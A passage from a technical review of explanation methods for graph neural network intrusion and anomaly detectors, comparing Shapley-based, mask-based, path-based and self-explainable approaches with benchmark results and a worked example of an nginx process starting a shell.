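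where S runs over all the sets of edges that leave out e, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in S come before e.

In the invented alert, only the order of nginx and the password file matters. Adding nginx first raises the score from 0.31 to 2.13, a rise of 1.81 (calculated before rounding). Adding it second raises the score from 0.69 to 3.05, a rise of 2.36. The average rise is 2.08. The password file adds 0.38 when it comes first and 0.92 when it comes second, an average of 0.65.

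Shapley values sum to the difference between the full score and the empty score. An edge that never changes the score gets zero, and edges with identical effects get equal values. In the example with two copies of the account list, each copy would get 2.35, so both would appear in the explanation.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of edges, which means 8 runs of the detector for three edges but more than a million for twenty. Practical methods therefore use samples. GraphSVX, from 2021, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for sampled combinations of nodes and features. GNNShap, from 2024, estimates values for edges and processes its samples in parallel on a graphics processor. Neither needs the model's gradients, but a sampled estimate can change each time it is calculated. Many sampled graphs are also unlike anything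 a computer would produce, such as a shell with no parent process, so the detector's output for them may mean little.

### Searching for a subgraph

An analyst would probably rather see a connected subgraph than a list of scattered edges. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for such subgraphs directly.

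The search starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time, keeping only connected pieces, until the piece is small enough. There are too many sequences of removals to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search. It runs down the tree many times, and at each step it favors removals that led to high-value pieces on earlier runs, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It then returns the small piece with the highest value.

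SubgraphX scores a subgraph with a Shapley calculation that treats the whole subgraph as one player and the surrounding nodes as the others. To reduce computation, it leaves out nodes more than L edges away, since a network with L layers passes information over at most L edges, and it samples combinations of the remaining nodes instead of evaluating them all.

The answer depends on the maximum size, which the designer has to set. If we treat the context edges of the invented alert as the pieces, a limit of one edge returns nginx, with a value of 2.08. A limit of two returns nginx and the password file, with a combined value of 2.74. Raising the limit further does not increase the value, because libc has no effect on the score.

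SubgraphX needs only the model's outputs and its number of layers, but it is slow. When Wang and colleagues ran it with default settings on the Cora citation graph, it exceeded their limit of ten minutes per node. That would be too slow for a live alert queue, though possibly acceptable for the few alerts that turn into incidents. SubgraphX also favors connected subgraphs, which may hide part of an intrusion. An intrusion can leave traces in two parts of a graph linked only by a long chain of ordinary events, and a small connected subgraph can't contain both.

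### Learned masks

GNNExplainer, from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, replaces the search with training. It gives each edge a weight ω between 0 and 1, multiplies the edges by these weights, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until a faded version of the graph still produces the prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues write the version in common use as

minimise over Ω: CE( Y, Φ(G, Ω) ) + α Σ ω + β H(Ω)

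CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction Y and the network's output Φ on the faded graph. It is low when the faded graph still gives the same answer. The α term charges for every bit of edge weight kept, so the explanation stays small. H is the average entropy of the weights,

H(Ω) = −(1/|E|) Σ ( ω ln ω + (1 − ω) ln(1 − ω) )

which is highest at ω = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the β term pushes each edge towards a clear yes or no. A similar mask can cover node features. For features that it fades out, GNNExplainer substitutes values drawn from the data, because a value of zero can itself be informative.

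To explain an anomaly score, the objective's target Y must be that the event would not occur. If Y is instead the event that occurred, "bash connects", the cross-entropy is −ln p, which is the anomaly score itself. Minimising it masks out the nginx and password-file edges, because they made the event unlikely. The size term then removes libc, leaving the explanation empty.

If we use that target, hold attention fixed and leave out the entropy term, a penalty of α = 0.005 per edge gives nginx and the password file weights of 1 and libc a weight of 0. The first two edges get the same weight even though nginx contributes three times as much as the password file. With α = 0.15, only nginx remains, so whether the analyst sees the password file depends on a setting unrelated to the incident.

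He, Rafiey and colleagues show that this is typical of the method. If the sign of an edge's gradient doesn't change as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, GNNExplainer's main objective pushes the weight to 1 if the gradient is positive and to 0 if it is negative, regardless of its size. They trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to a list of the edges with positive gradients (a cosine similarity of 0.998). Blue edges that counted against a "red" prediction scored zero, as did irrelevant grey edges. A second run with the target reversed recovered the blue edges, so an analyst who also wants to see what made an event look normal needs two runs.

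The condition about signs held for most edges when the networks classified single nodes. When they classified whole graphs, almost every gradient changed sign at some point. GNNExplainer may therefore be less predictable when explaining a score for a time window than a score for one process.

In a case study of attacks on a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, Wang and colleagues found that GNNExplainer marked almost everything as important and nothing as counting against the anomaly. Their own method, which fits a simple formula to the effects of neighbours at each distance, explained one attack more usefully. The attackers had faked a pressure sensor's readings to trigger a cleaning pump repeatedly, and the model had flagged a different pump. The explanation showed the chain from the sensor through the first pump to the second. The study compared the methods visually on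 three attacks, so it doesn't show how often either would help.

#### Training one explainer for many alerts

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every explanation, whereas PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), trains a small neural network once and reuses it for new explanations. For each edge, this network takes the embeddings of the two endpoints and of the node to explain, and outputs a number that sets the probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer samples random graphs using these probabilities and checks whether the detector still gives its original prediction.

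This suits a SOC with thousands of alerts, but the explainer depends on the embeddings of one model and would need retraining whenever the detector changed. A SOC also has plenty of benign events but very few attacks to train it on, so the explainer may work worst on the alerts that matter most. Wang and colleagues tested explanations on versions of a network saved during training. They found signs that PGExplainer and GNNExplainer pointed to relevant-looking edges even when the network performed badly, so such explanations could reassure an auditor about a broken detector.

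*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which decides separately for each layer whether the network needs an edge, so it can show the routes that information takes. GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a baseline vector learned together with the mask, rather than with zero, because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them are removed. Like PGExplainer, it trains one small network for many cases, but that network receives only what the detector has computed up to the layer being masked.

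The restriction addresses what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. A method that optimises a mask for one known prediction can find a small set of edges that would have been enough to produce that prediction, even if the model used many more. To measure this, they trained a network to predict whether a node had more edges of one colour than of another. The network had to count both colours, so the correct explanation was every edge of either colour.

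| Method | Share of marked edges that were right | Share of right edges found |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| Exhaustive removal search | 100% | 16.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, trained separately for each case | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained on many cases | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer typically kept a single edge of the larger colour, since one edge is a majority when no others remain. When the answer was "no", it could keep no edges. Similarly, if an intruder's shell opened forty unusual files and any one of them was enough to keep the score high, the explanation could include only one, chosen arbitrarily, and the analyst might check only that file.

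### Following a walk through the layers

An edge's attribution score doesn't identify the path that information took through the graph. If nginx read a tampered configuration file and then started bash, the nginx edge carries information about both events, and a value of 2.08 for that edge doesn't separate their contributions.

GNN-LRP, from 2020, attributes the output to walks, which are sequences of nodes with one step per layer. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules. He, Rafiey and colleagues use a gradient form, in which the value of a walk is the product of the derivatives along its steps, multiplied by the features of its starting node.

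Suppose the invented detector had two layers, and that nginx's message effect of −15 consisted of −12 from the configuration file and −3 from nginx's own features. With bash's attention weight of 0.2, the walk from the file through nginx to bash contributes −2.4 to z. The walk that starts at nginx, stays there for one layer and then goes to bash contributes −0.6. The two walks add up to the nginx edge's contribution of −3, and the analyst can see that most of it came from the file.

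The number of walks multiplies with every layer, so if each node has ten neighbours, a three-layer network has 1,000 walks into a single node. The software therefore has to look for the strongest without listing them all. He, Rafiey and colleagues work backwards through the layers and keep only the best continuation at each node. They tested this search on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, with a four-layer network that predicted the distance to the nearest infection. It found the true path in 99.1% of cases, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximate search, and both took about eight seconds.

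Those results are encouraging for tracing an intrusion, but an infection that spreads along every edge is much simpler than an attacker who chooses where to go. Walk methods also need access to all of the network's internal values, and in 2020 Schlichtkrull and colleagues thought that adapting LRP to networks with attention would take significant engineering. Even with that work done, a walk shows how information moved through the model's layers, which need not match the order of events on the machine.

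### Comparing the methods

Ying and colleagues found GNNExplainer 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients or attention at recovering shapes they had planted in artificial graphs. More recent comparisons have mostly favoured gradients. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) generated about two million explanations with eight methods. The table gives their results for classifying edges, the task closest to predicting an event's type. They removed edges in the order each method ranked them and checked how often the output fell faster than with a random order. A random ranking would score roughly 0.5.

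| Method | Faster than random order | Edges removed before the prediction changed (at most 100) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 49 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 51 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradients | 0.63 | 55 | 0.02 |
| LRP | 0.58 | 64 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 63 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 83 | 12.43 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient × input for most tasks, since integrated gradients are barely better and take far longer. For an edge with a weight of 1, multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't change it, so gradient × input probably does better than plain gradients because it keeps the sign, which saliency methods often drop.

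They attribute the poor results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals. This seems wrong, because GNNExplainer trains its mask with the model's gradients and GraphMask uses the model's hidden vectors. He, Rafiey and colleagues give a more convincing explanation, which is that a mask that pushes every weight towards 0 or 1 discards the size of the effects, so it has little information left for ranking the edges it keeps. That would also help to explain why GraphMask did so well at finding the right set of edges in the colour test but came last here. The benchmark counted ties as failures, so GraphMask's score below 0.5 doesn't mean it was worse than guessing.

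GNNExplainer and GraphMask also gave somewhat different results when run twice on the same input, while the other six methods gave identical results. To reproduce an explanation from either of these two methods months later, an auditor would need the random seed as well as the model.

The benchmark used citation, software-developer, film and artificial graphs, with no security data. It left out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP because they didn't meet its requirements for licences or for supported tasks and outputs. The best method also depends on the model. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) chose integrated gradients for two standard graph networks but Shapley-based methods for networks built on graph kernels, which compare parts of the input with learned patterns.

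The third column of the table shows that even with the best ranking, it took about 49 removals on average to change a prediction. This is discouraging for a SOC, because an analyst who sees only the top five edges may be seeing a small part of what supported the prediction.

### Feature attribution on real network alerts

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) tested feature attribution on data from a working SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. The data covered 60 days of alerts from Suricata, which compares network traffic with known attack signatures. People had labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a recurrent network on a balanced sample of the groups, and it classified more than 99% of the test cases correctly. They then explained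 2,000 of its decisions with four methods.

The four attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the features. The analysts at the security operations center (SOC) also named five features they considered essential for judging an alert.

| Method | Correlation with effect on the output | Largest change in the explanation for a similar alert | Overlap with the analysts' five features |
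|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures. On average, its top features included between three and four of the analysts' five features. Integrated gradients, which led the graph benchmark, came last on two of the three measures. The choice of reference may account for part of these gaps. The study's version of SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT but averages over many reference records, had only about half of DeepLIFT's correlation.

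The overlap with the analysts' features shows that the explanations were plausible, but Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that it validates the methods. No analyst used the explanations to make a decision, so the study can't show whether they would save time or prevent mistakes. The model was also a classifier trained on labeled alerts, and it neither used a graph nor produced an anomaly score.

The features limit what analysts can learn from these explanations. One of the five, SCAS, records whether a clustering algorithm had already classified the group of alerts as an outlier. Two others measure how similar the group is to earlier ones. An analyst who reads that an alert is important because SCAS is 1 learns that another program flagged it as unusual, but still has to find out why. The paper describes one LIME explanation in which a reason for calling an alert important was that SCAS was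 at most 1, which is true of every alert because SCAS is always either 0 or 1.

### What a ranked list leaves out

For the invented alert, the best of these methods would give the analyst scores like 2.08 for nginx executing bash, 0.65 for bash reading /etc/passwd, and 0 for bash reading libc. This corrects the attention weights, which put libc first. It is also much better than a score of 3.05 alone, but it still only lists the parts of the alert.

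The list is ordered by size of effect, not by time. The two orders happen to agree here because nginx starting the shell had the larger effect and also came before the shell read the file. If the file read had the larger effect, it would be listed first, and an analyst in a hurry could think it happened first.

Attribution can also lose the direction of an edge. Many graph networks add a reversed copy of every edge so that information can flow both ways, and an attribution method may highlight the copy. An analyst who sees a highlighted link between bash and a socket then can't tell whether data came in or went out, which is a large part of what an incident report must establish. Masks and unsigned gradients also don't show whether an edge made the event look more or less normal.

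A list of attributions doesn't show how the parts interact, either. Suppose one detector adds 1.5 to the score when a shell reads the account list and another 1.5 when a web server starts the shell. A second detector adds 3 only when both happen. Each edge has a Shapley value of 1.5 under both detectors. With the first detector, an analyst who finds an innocent reason for one edge still has half the score to explain. With the second, the whole score comes from the combination, and neither edge is suspicious alone.

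Feature attributions are harder to interpret when the features are embeddings. A detector can't process the path /etc/passwd directly, so it converts the path into a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers that have no individual meaning. An attribution of 0.4 to the 17th number is useless to an analyst. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, the software can add the attributions of all the numbers to get one value for the path, because these methods divide a total among the inputs. The weights in a learned mask aren't shares of a total, so adding them has no such justification. Even a correct sum doesn't show whether the model responded to the folder, the file name or the path being new to the model.

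Turning the list into sentences doesn't add what is missing. The software Nerini and colleagues built for their benchmark can insert the highest-ranked features and edges into a template, as in a loan refusal "primarily due to a high Debt-to-Income Ratio (importance: 0.73)". They didn't evaluate this part. The invented alert would become "flagged primarily because nginx executed bash (importance: 2.08)", which reads well but only restates the list.

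## Adapting explanation methods to several relation types

A ranked list of edges soon gets too long to read, and an obvious way to shorten it is to add up the values for each relation type. For the invented alert, the totals are:

| Relation type | Attention | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Executes | 0.2 | 2.08 |
| Reads | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The alert is mainly about reading files according to attention, but mainly about one program starting another according to Shapley values. The Shapley totals are the better guide, but neither total distinguishes the password file from libc. An analyst who sees 0.65 for "reads" has two files to check, although libc added nothing to the score. Totals also grow with the number of edges, so a hundred routine reads worth 0.03 each would add up to 3, and "executes" would rank second.

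A useful explanation therefore has to keep both the types and the individual entities, but most methods in the previous section keep only the entities.

### What goes wrong when types are ignored

The quickest way to run a method like SubgraphX on a heterogeneous graph is to merge all node and edge types into one untyped graph. Jiang, Ali and colleagues, whose test of HAN's meta-path weights was discussed earlier, warn that the resulting explanation can mislead even if the method is sound.

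Merging relation types into one loses the meaning of each link. Suppose bash reads libc on one machine and overwrites it on another. Reading libc is routine, but overwriting it could let an attacker run code inside nearly every program. In the merged graph, both machines have the same link between bash and libc, so an explanation that highlights this link fits both equally well.

Deleting one edge can also affect several meta-paths at once. Suppose the detector that flagged Eva's account uses two meta-path views, one joining accounts that log in to the same host and the other joining accounts that log in to hosts in the same part of the network. Eva's login to the file server creates connections in both views. If deleting the login lowers her score from 6.1 to 2.5, the drop could come from removing her connections to accounts that share the server, her connections to accounts that use the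 same part of the network, or both.

The network then combines its views, which can hide a view's contribution. In the formula for the invented alert, suppose one view adds −3 to z and another adds +3. The total is z = 1 and the score is 0.31, the same as with no context. A method that removes both views together finds no effect. But without the +3 view, which lowers the score, z would be −2 and the score 2.13, which is enough for an alert.

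### MetaXplain's rules

Jiang, Ali and colleagues propose MetaXplain to deal with these problems. It is a set of rules for applying existing explanation methods to networks that, like HAN, compute one vector per meta-path view and then combine the vectors.

The first rule calls for a separate explanation of each view:

E(v) = { E₁(v), …, E_M(v) }

Here v is the node to explain, M is the number of meta-paths, and Eₘ(v) may refer only to nodes and edges in view m.

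The second rule confines every change to one view and to connections that the schema allows. GNNExplainer, for example, gets one mask per view instead of a shared one:

G̃ₘ = Gₘ ⊙ Wₘ

Gₘ is the part of view m around the node, Wₘ holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, and ⊙ multiplies them edge by edge. An optional weight for each view scales the influence of its whole meta-path.

The third rule measures what each view contributes before the network combines them. With access to gradients, the software can take the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the view's own vector. Without access, it can switch off one view and leave the others alone:

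sₘ = D( f(G₁, …, Gₘ, …, G_M), f(G₁, …, ∅, …, G_M) )

where f is the model's output, ∅ is an empty view in place of Gₘ, and D measures how far the two outputs differ. In the example with −3 and +3, switching off the suspicious view lowers the score by 0.30, and switching off the reassuring one raises it by 1.81. The hidden contributions are visible again, but MetaXplain turns each into a number that is never negative, so an analyst would see 0.30 and 1.81 without learning that the larger one counted against an alert. For an anomaly score, it would be better to keep the signs.

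The second rule has a drawback in security because both of Eva's views come from the same login. If her connection to an auditor is removed in one view while the login's effects remain in the other, the result is something no log could contain. The change is valid under the schema only in that the types fit. The software also has to look up which server the two accounts share, since a meta-path view omits it.

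### How existing methods performed under these rules

Jiang, Ali and colleagues applied five existing methods under these rules to HAN and HAN-GCN, the variant without attention between neighbours. They cut each explanation to a fixed size, ran the model on that alone and counted how often its prediction stayed the same. As a control, they repeated the test with a random selection of the same kind and size. The table gives the percentage of predictions preserved on the two academic datasets. PGM-Explainer, in the table, changes node features at random and uses statistical tests to find which changes are associated with a different prediction. For comparison, they also included xPath, a separate method for heterogeneous graphs.

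| Method | ACM, HAN | ACM, HAN-GCN | DBLP, HAN | DBLP, HAN-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (edges and features) | 88.2 | 60.6 | 95.6 | 71.6 |
| Random edges and features | 85.8 | 72.4 | 78.4 | 93.2 |
| GNNShap (edges) | 94.8 | 80.8 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| GraphSVX (edges) | 94.6 | 77.4 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| xPath (edges) | 81.6 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 81.2 |
| Random edges | 87.6 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 93.8 |
| Gradients (nodes) | 97.6 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
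| PGM-Explainer (nodes) | 95.4 | 84.4 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Random nodes | 89.2 | 75.2 | 82.0 | 93.6 |

On DBLP, GNNExplainer does much better than random masks with HAN (95.6% against 78.4%) but much worse with HAN-GCN (71.6% against 93.2%). It also does worse than random masks on ACM with HAN-GCN. Jiang, Ali and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and test. GNNExplainer learns weights that fade edges gradually, but the test keeps some edges and deletes the rest, and HAN-GCN's fixed averaging is more sensitive to deletions. This explanation is plausible, and it matters in practice because an analyst also sees a short list with everything else removed.

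The random rows show that almost any selection preserves about 93% of HAN-GCN's predictions on DBLP, so a high percentage means little without a control.

GNNExplainer does worse on the test that removes the explanation and keeps the rest. Removing its selection did not change more predictions than removing a random one in any of the six combinations of dataset and network. On IMDB with HAN, removing GNNExplainer's selection changed 7.2% of predictions, while removing a random one changed 14.2%. GNNShap did better than its random control in both tests in all six combinations, which makes it the safest choice of the edge methods here.

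The comparison doesn't show how much the three rules help, because it doesn't include the same methods run on a merged graph. The case for the rules therefore depends on the argument about types.

In a further experiment, Jiang, Ali and colleagues kept only the nodes with the largest gradients and retrained the network on the reduced graph. On IMDB with HAN-GCN, the original network did clearly worse on this graph, but the retrained one recovered most of the loss and sometimes beat the original. The reduced graph still held the relevant information, and the original network did badly partly because the graph differed from its training data. An anomaly detector may be even more sensitive to this difference, since a process missing most of its ordinary events is itself anomalous.

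### xPath: a cause and the route it took

Sorting edges by meta-path still doesn't show how a distant entity affected the flagged one. *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents xPath, a method in which each explanation consists of a cause node and a path from it to the node being explained. In the paper's example, a network classifies an author as an AI researcher, and an explainer identifies a second author as the reason. The two share a co-author and have also published at the same conference, and each connection would be a different reason for the classification.

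The same thing can happen on a host. Suppose nginx read the password file and then started bash, which also read the file. Information about the file can reach bash directly or through nginx. Deleting the file would remove both routes. Deleting only the edge between the file and nginx would leave the direct route but cut the one through nginx, along with longer routes such as the one from the file through nginx and the web server log to bash.

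xPath blocks a single path by adding copies of nodes, which Li and colleagues call proxies. To block the path file, nginx, bash, it takes these steps:

1. Add a copy of nginx with the same type and features.
2. Let the copy receive messages from the file, and from itself if nginx has a connection to itself.
3. Let the copy send messages to everything that nginx sends messages to, apart from bash and the file.
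4. Delete the edge that carries messages from the file to the original nginx.

Information about the file can now reach bash through the copy and then the log, but not directly from nginx. The original nginx still sends bash everything it received from other nodes. On a longer path, every node between the two ends gets a copy. Li and colleagues prove that this blocks exactly the routes that follow the path, including those that go back and forth along it, and leaves an equivalent of every other route into the target.

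The proof is about routes and doesn't guarantee that the numbers on the remaining routes stay the same. If nginx weights its inputs with a softmax, losing the file raises the weights of its other inputs, as losing libc did in the invented alert. Part of the measured effect may then come from this redistribution.

After the rewiring, xPath runs the model again and computes an influence score:

I = c + p(y, G) − p(y, G′)

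Here p(y, G) is the probability of the original label y on the original graph, and p(y, G′) is its probability on the rewired one. The constant c is +1 if the predicted label changes and −1 if it stays the same, so a path that changes the label always ranks at least as high as one that doesn't. In one example, a model predicted a paper's topic. The path from another paper through a shared author scored 1.04, and the path through a shared subject scored −1.00. Li and colleagues conclude that the shared author was the main reason for the label. Blocking the author path lowered the label's probability by only 0.04, but this was enough to change the prediction, so another label must have been almost as probable from the start.

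A graph has too many paths to test them all. xPath starts at the target, tries a few random one-step extensions of each path it has kept, scores the results, and keeps the best. It repeats this at most once per network layer. For the three-layer model on DBLP, it kept two paths and tried ten extensions of each, so it scored at most 60 rewired graphs per explanation. Random extension could be a weakness on a host. If a process has 3,000 neighbours, ten draws have a 1 in 300 chance of including the one that matters.

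Li and colleagues compared xPath with six other methods on ACM, DBLP and IMDB. They gave the model only an explanation of about five nodes and counted how often the predicted label changed, so a lower count is better. SimpleHGN in the table is a version of GAT for several relation types. ReFine and Gem train a network to select edges.

| Method | Labels changed, DBLP, 3-layer SimpleHGN | Labels changed, ACM, HGT | Hours for all DBLP explanations, same SimpleHGN |
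|---|---|---|---|
| xPath | 0.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| Attention, multiplied along paths | 4.9% | 0.2% | not given |
| SubgraphX | 5.9% | 1.4% | 27.9 |
| Nearest nodes | 7.0% | 0.7% | not given |
| ReFine | 14.5% | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| PGM-Explainer | 31.9% | 46.7% | 46.0 |
| Gem | 32.1% | 1.9% | 84.5 |

xPath has a clear lead on DBLP, and with about 1,000 test nodes it needed roughly four seconds per explanation. The row for the nearest nodes is sobering for the others. That method never looks at the model, yet it beat three methods that did.

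On the ACM dataset with the HGT model, xPath's explanations changed the label 5.5% of the time, which was worse than attention's 0.2%. The failed explanations contained no authors. Subjects have many more connections than authors do, so paths from paper to subject to paper filled the explanations. When Li and colleagues replaced the last path with the best one that included an author, label changes fell to 0.0%. They chose this remedy after studying the failures on the same data, so it still needs to be tested on other data. The problem is likely to recur in security, where paths through shared libraries could displace the one path through a login. Reserving a place for each relation type would be a simple precaution.

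Jiang, Ali and colleagues report much less favourable results for xPath. In the test that keeps only the explanation, it did worse than random edges in five of their six combinations. Part of the reason may be that they used HAN and HAN-GCN, which compute on meta-path views that omit a path's intermediate nodes. Explanation sizes also differed. Li and colleagues add that such tests treat several paths as one subgraph, although xPath scores each path separately. Together, the two studies suggest trying xPath on networks that pass messages along the original edges, and always including a random control.

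### Features on different types of node

Some evidence is in an entity's features. When bash connects to a socket, the edge looks the same whether the port number is common or unusual. *HENCE-X* (Lv, Zhang and Chen, 2023) gives an academic example in which a network labels an author, Joan, as a database researcher. She published at an AI conference and an information retrieval conference and worked with an AI researcher, so her neighbours would suggest another label. Words in her research keywords, such as "pruning" and "efficiently", explain the label the network gave her.

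Many explainers use one feature mask for all nodes, which makes no sense when node types have different features, such as a department for a user and a path for a file. HENCE-X treats every feature of every node as a separate variable and needs only the model's outputs. It changes features at random and records whether the score for the original label ends up near its highest value, near its lowest or in between. It then searches these samples for a Markov blanket, a set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the prediction. It also ensures that the nodes with these features form a connected subgraph.

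Lv and colleagues prove that HENCE-X finds the Markov blanket if a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilistic dependencies) can represent the model's behaviour exactly. They also report that it outperformed earlier methods on three real datasets. Like other feature attribution methods, HENCE-X may pick out single numbers in a file path's embedding that mean nothing to a security analyst.

According to the paper that introduced HiSE, HGExplainer extends GNNExplainer by learning structure and feature masks on each meta-path view and then combining them.

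HiSE avoids both masks and random changes. For each view, it collects the neighbours within a few steps of the target and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for them:

minimise over s: Σᵢ μᵢ ( ŷᵢ − s·xᵢ )² + λ ‖s‖₁

where xᵢ holds the features of neighbour i, ŷᵢ is the network's output for it, and μᵢ is larger for neighbours with stronger connections to the target. The last term pushes most of the weights in s to zero, so only a few features remain. HiSE then runs the network on each view alone. The closer the outputs are to those for the full graph, the more the view's feature weights count in the final sum.

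The comparison with the full graph covers all nodes of the target's type, so the view weights are the same for every alert, like β in HAN. HiSE also averages the feature weights over all classes. As the formula stands, a feature that raises the probability of one class as much as it lowers that of another would get an average weight of zero. An anomaly score has only one output, so this cancellation would not occur.

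Li and colleagues tested HiSE on two academic datasets and four networks. They added random noise features and had each method choose the 10 or 20 most important features for a node. They then trained new networks on those features alone and checked how often these agreed with the original network. HiSE had the highest agreement in 13 of 16 settings. With HGT on ACM and 10 features, it reached 0.86, against 0.78 for HENCE-X, 0.73 for GNNExplainer, 0.72 for random features and 0.69 for HGExplainer. HENCE-X did worse than random features in 7 of the 16 settings, which contrasts with the results its designers reported. The test limited HENCE-X to 50 neighbours of each type and 2,000 samples, which may have lowered its scores. Because the test retrains the network, it measures how useful the features are to a new model, and the original may have relied on different ones.

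The differences in running time are harder to dispute:

| Seconds per node | HiSE | GNNExplainer | HGExplainer | HENCE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 0.37 | 1.63 | 2.74 | 83.70 |
| HAN, MAG | 0.10 | 2.78 | 6.47 | 203.62 |
| HGT, ACM | 3.77 | 4.49 | 9.14 | 847.49 |
| HGT, MAG | 0.74 | 4.36 | 8.95 | 367.70 |

HENCE-X takes up to 14 minutes per node, which is too slow for a live queue. HiSE is fast enough, but for HGT it treats each attention head as a view, and an analyst learns less from seeing a score attributed to "head 3" than to the relation "reads".

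In another test, HiSE's view weights agreed closely with HAN's own meta-path weights, with a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 or higher. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that HiSE recovers the importance the network learned. But with so few positive numbers, cosine similarity can be high even when the weights differ (weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have a similarity of 0.93 to equal weights), and the DBLP results for HAN showed that its weights may not reflect importance.

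### Explaining links and timed events

The methods described so far explain a node's label, but many security detectors score events, which are edges between two nodes. Explaining an event's score means searching the neighbourhoods of both endpoints. If each neighbourhood has 20 edges, the number of possible sets of edges rises from about a million for one endpoint to about a trillion for both.

*PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the search by considering only paths between the two endpoints. It first prunes the graph by repeatedly deleting nodes with too few connections, then learns a mask that favours edges on short paths and avoids nodes with very many connections. If a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies, a path through "vanilla" is informative, unlike one through "grocery". On a host, the same preference would help keep libc out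 of the explanation.

On a citation graph and a shopping graph, the method's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks relevant edges above irrelevant ones) was 9–35% higher than that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Human evaluators preferred its explanations in 78.79% of responses. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

PaGE-Link prunes entities that have only one connection, which in security could remove a file that an attacker drops and runs once. A more basic problem is that PaGE-Link explains why a model predicts a link, whereas an alert concerns a link the model scored as unlikely. If Eva's login got a high anomaly score because no colleague had ever used that server, there is no short path to show. The software could instead show the paths that usually precede such logins, such as one from user to department to colleague to server, and indicate that Eva's login lacks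 one.

PaGE-Link also ignores time. Li and colleagues describe HTGExplainer as a method that looks for subgraphs that preserve both the types and the order of events in a changing graph. It trains a neural network to choose edges, using each edge's type and time as inputs. For an analyst, preserving the order of events would rule out explanations in which the supposed cause happened after the event.

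### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to restrict the model so that it can't use anything the explanation leaves out. *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (Ferrini, Longa et al., 2024) does this with MPS-GNN, which selects meta-paths automatically and then builds a network with one layer for each relation in them. If the meta-path is "patient has prescription, prescription contains medication", nothing else in the database can affect the prediction.

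MPS-GNN builds a meta-path one relation at a time. It gives each neighbour an adjustable weight and selects the relation that could best separate positive from negative cases if those weights stood for real information. It then searches for a second relation that could supply that information, and continues until adding a relation no longer helps enough. With nine relation types and a limit of four steps, an exhaustive search would test 6,561 full-length paths, while this search scores at most 36 relations to build one path.

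The model can also count. In an example from Ferrini and colleagues, a patient is labelled positive only if they have at least two exempt prescriptions that each contain at least two medications. An earlier version, MP-GNN, could only detect whether such a path existed. Counting would suit attacks like password guessing, where 500 failed logins are much more suspicious than one.

MPS-GNN had the best F1 scores on three real databases, with 0.92 for predicting the length of intensive care stays (next best 0.89), 0.74 for whether a country is mainly Christian (0.72), and 0.83 for Formula 1 winners (0.72). When Ferrini and colleagues deleted 25%, 50% and 75% of the meta-path occurrences, F1 fell noticeably, which they take as evidence of faithfulness. This fall was to be expected, because the model uses only those meta-paths. The design is stronger evidence, because it prevents other relations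 from influencing the result.

A meta-path of this kind describes the whole model. An auditor could learn from it that a detector counts the files read by programs that a web server started, but an analyst couldn't use it to find out which of 40 files mattered in this alert. Ferrini and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee that node features are treated transparently. The largest obstacle in security is that MPS-GNN needs labelled examples of both classes for training, while most detectors in this field train on benign activity alone.

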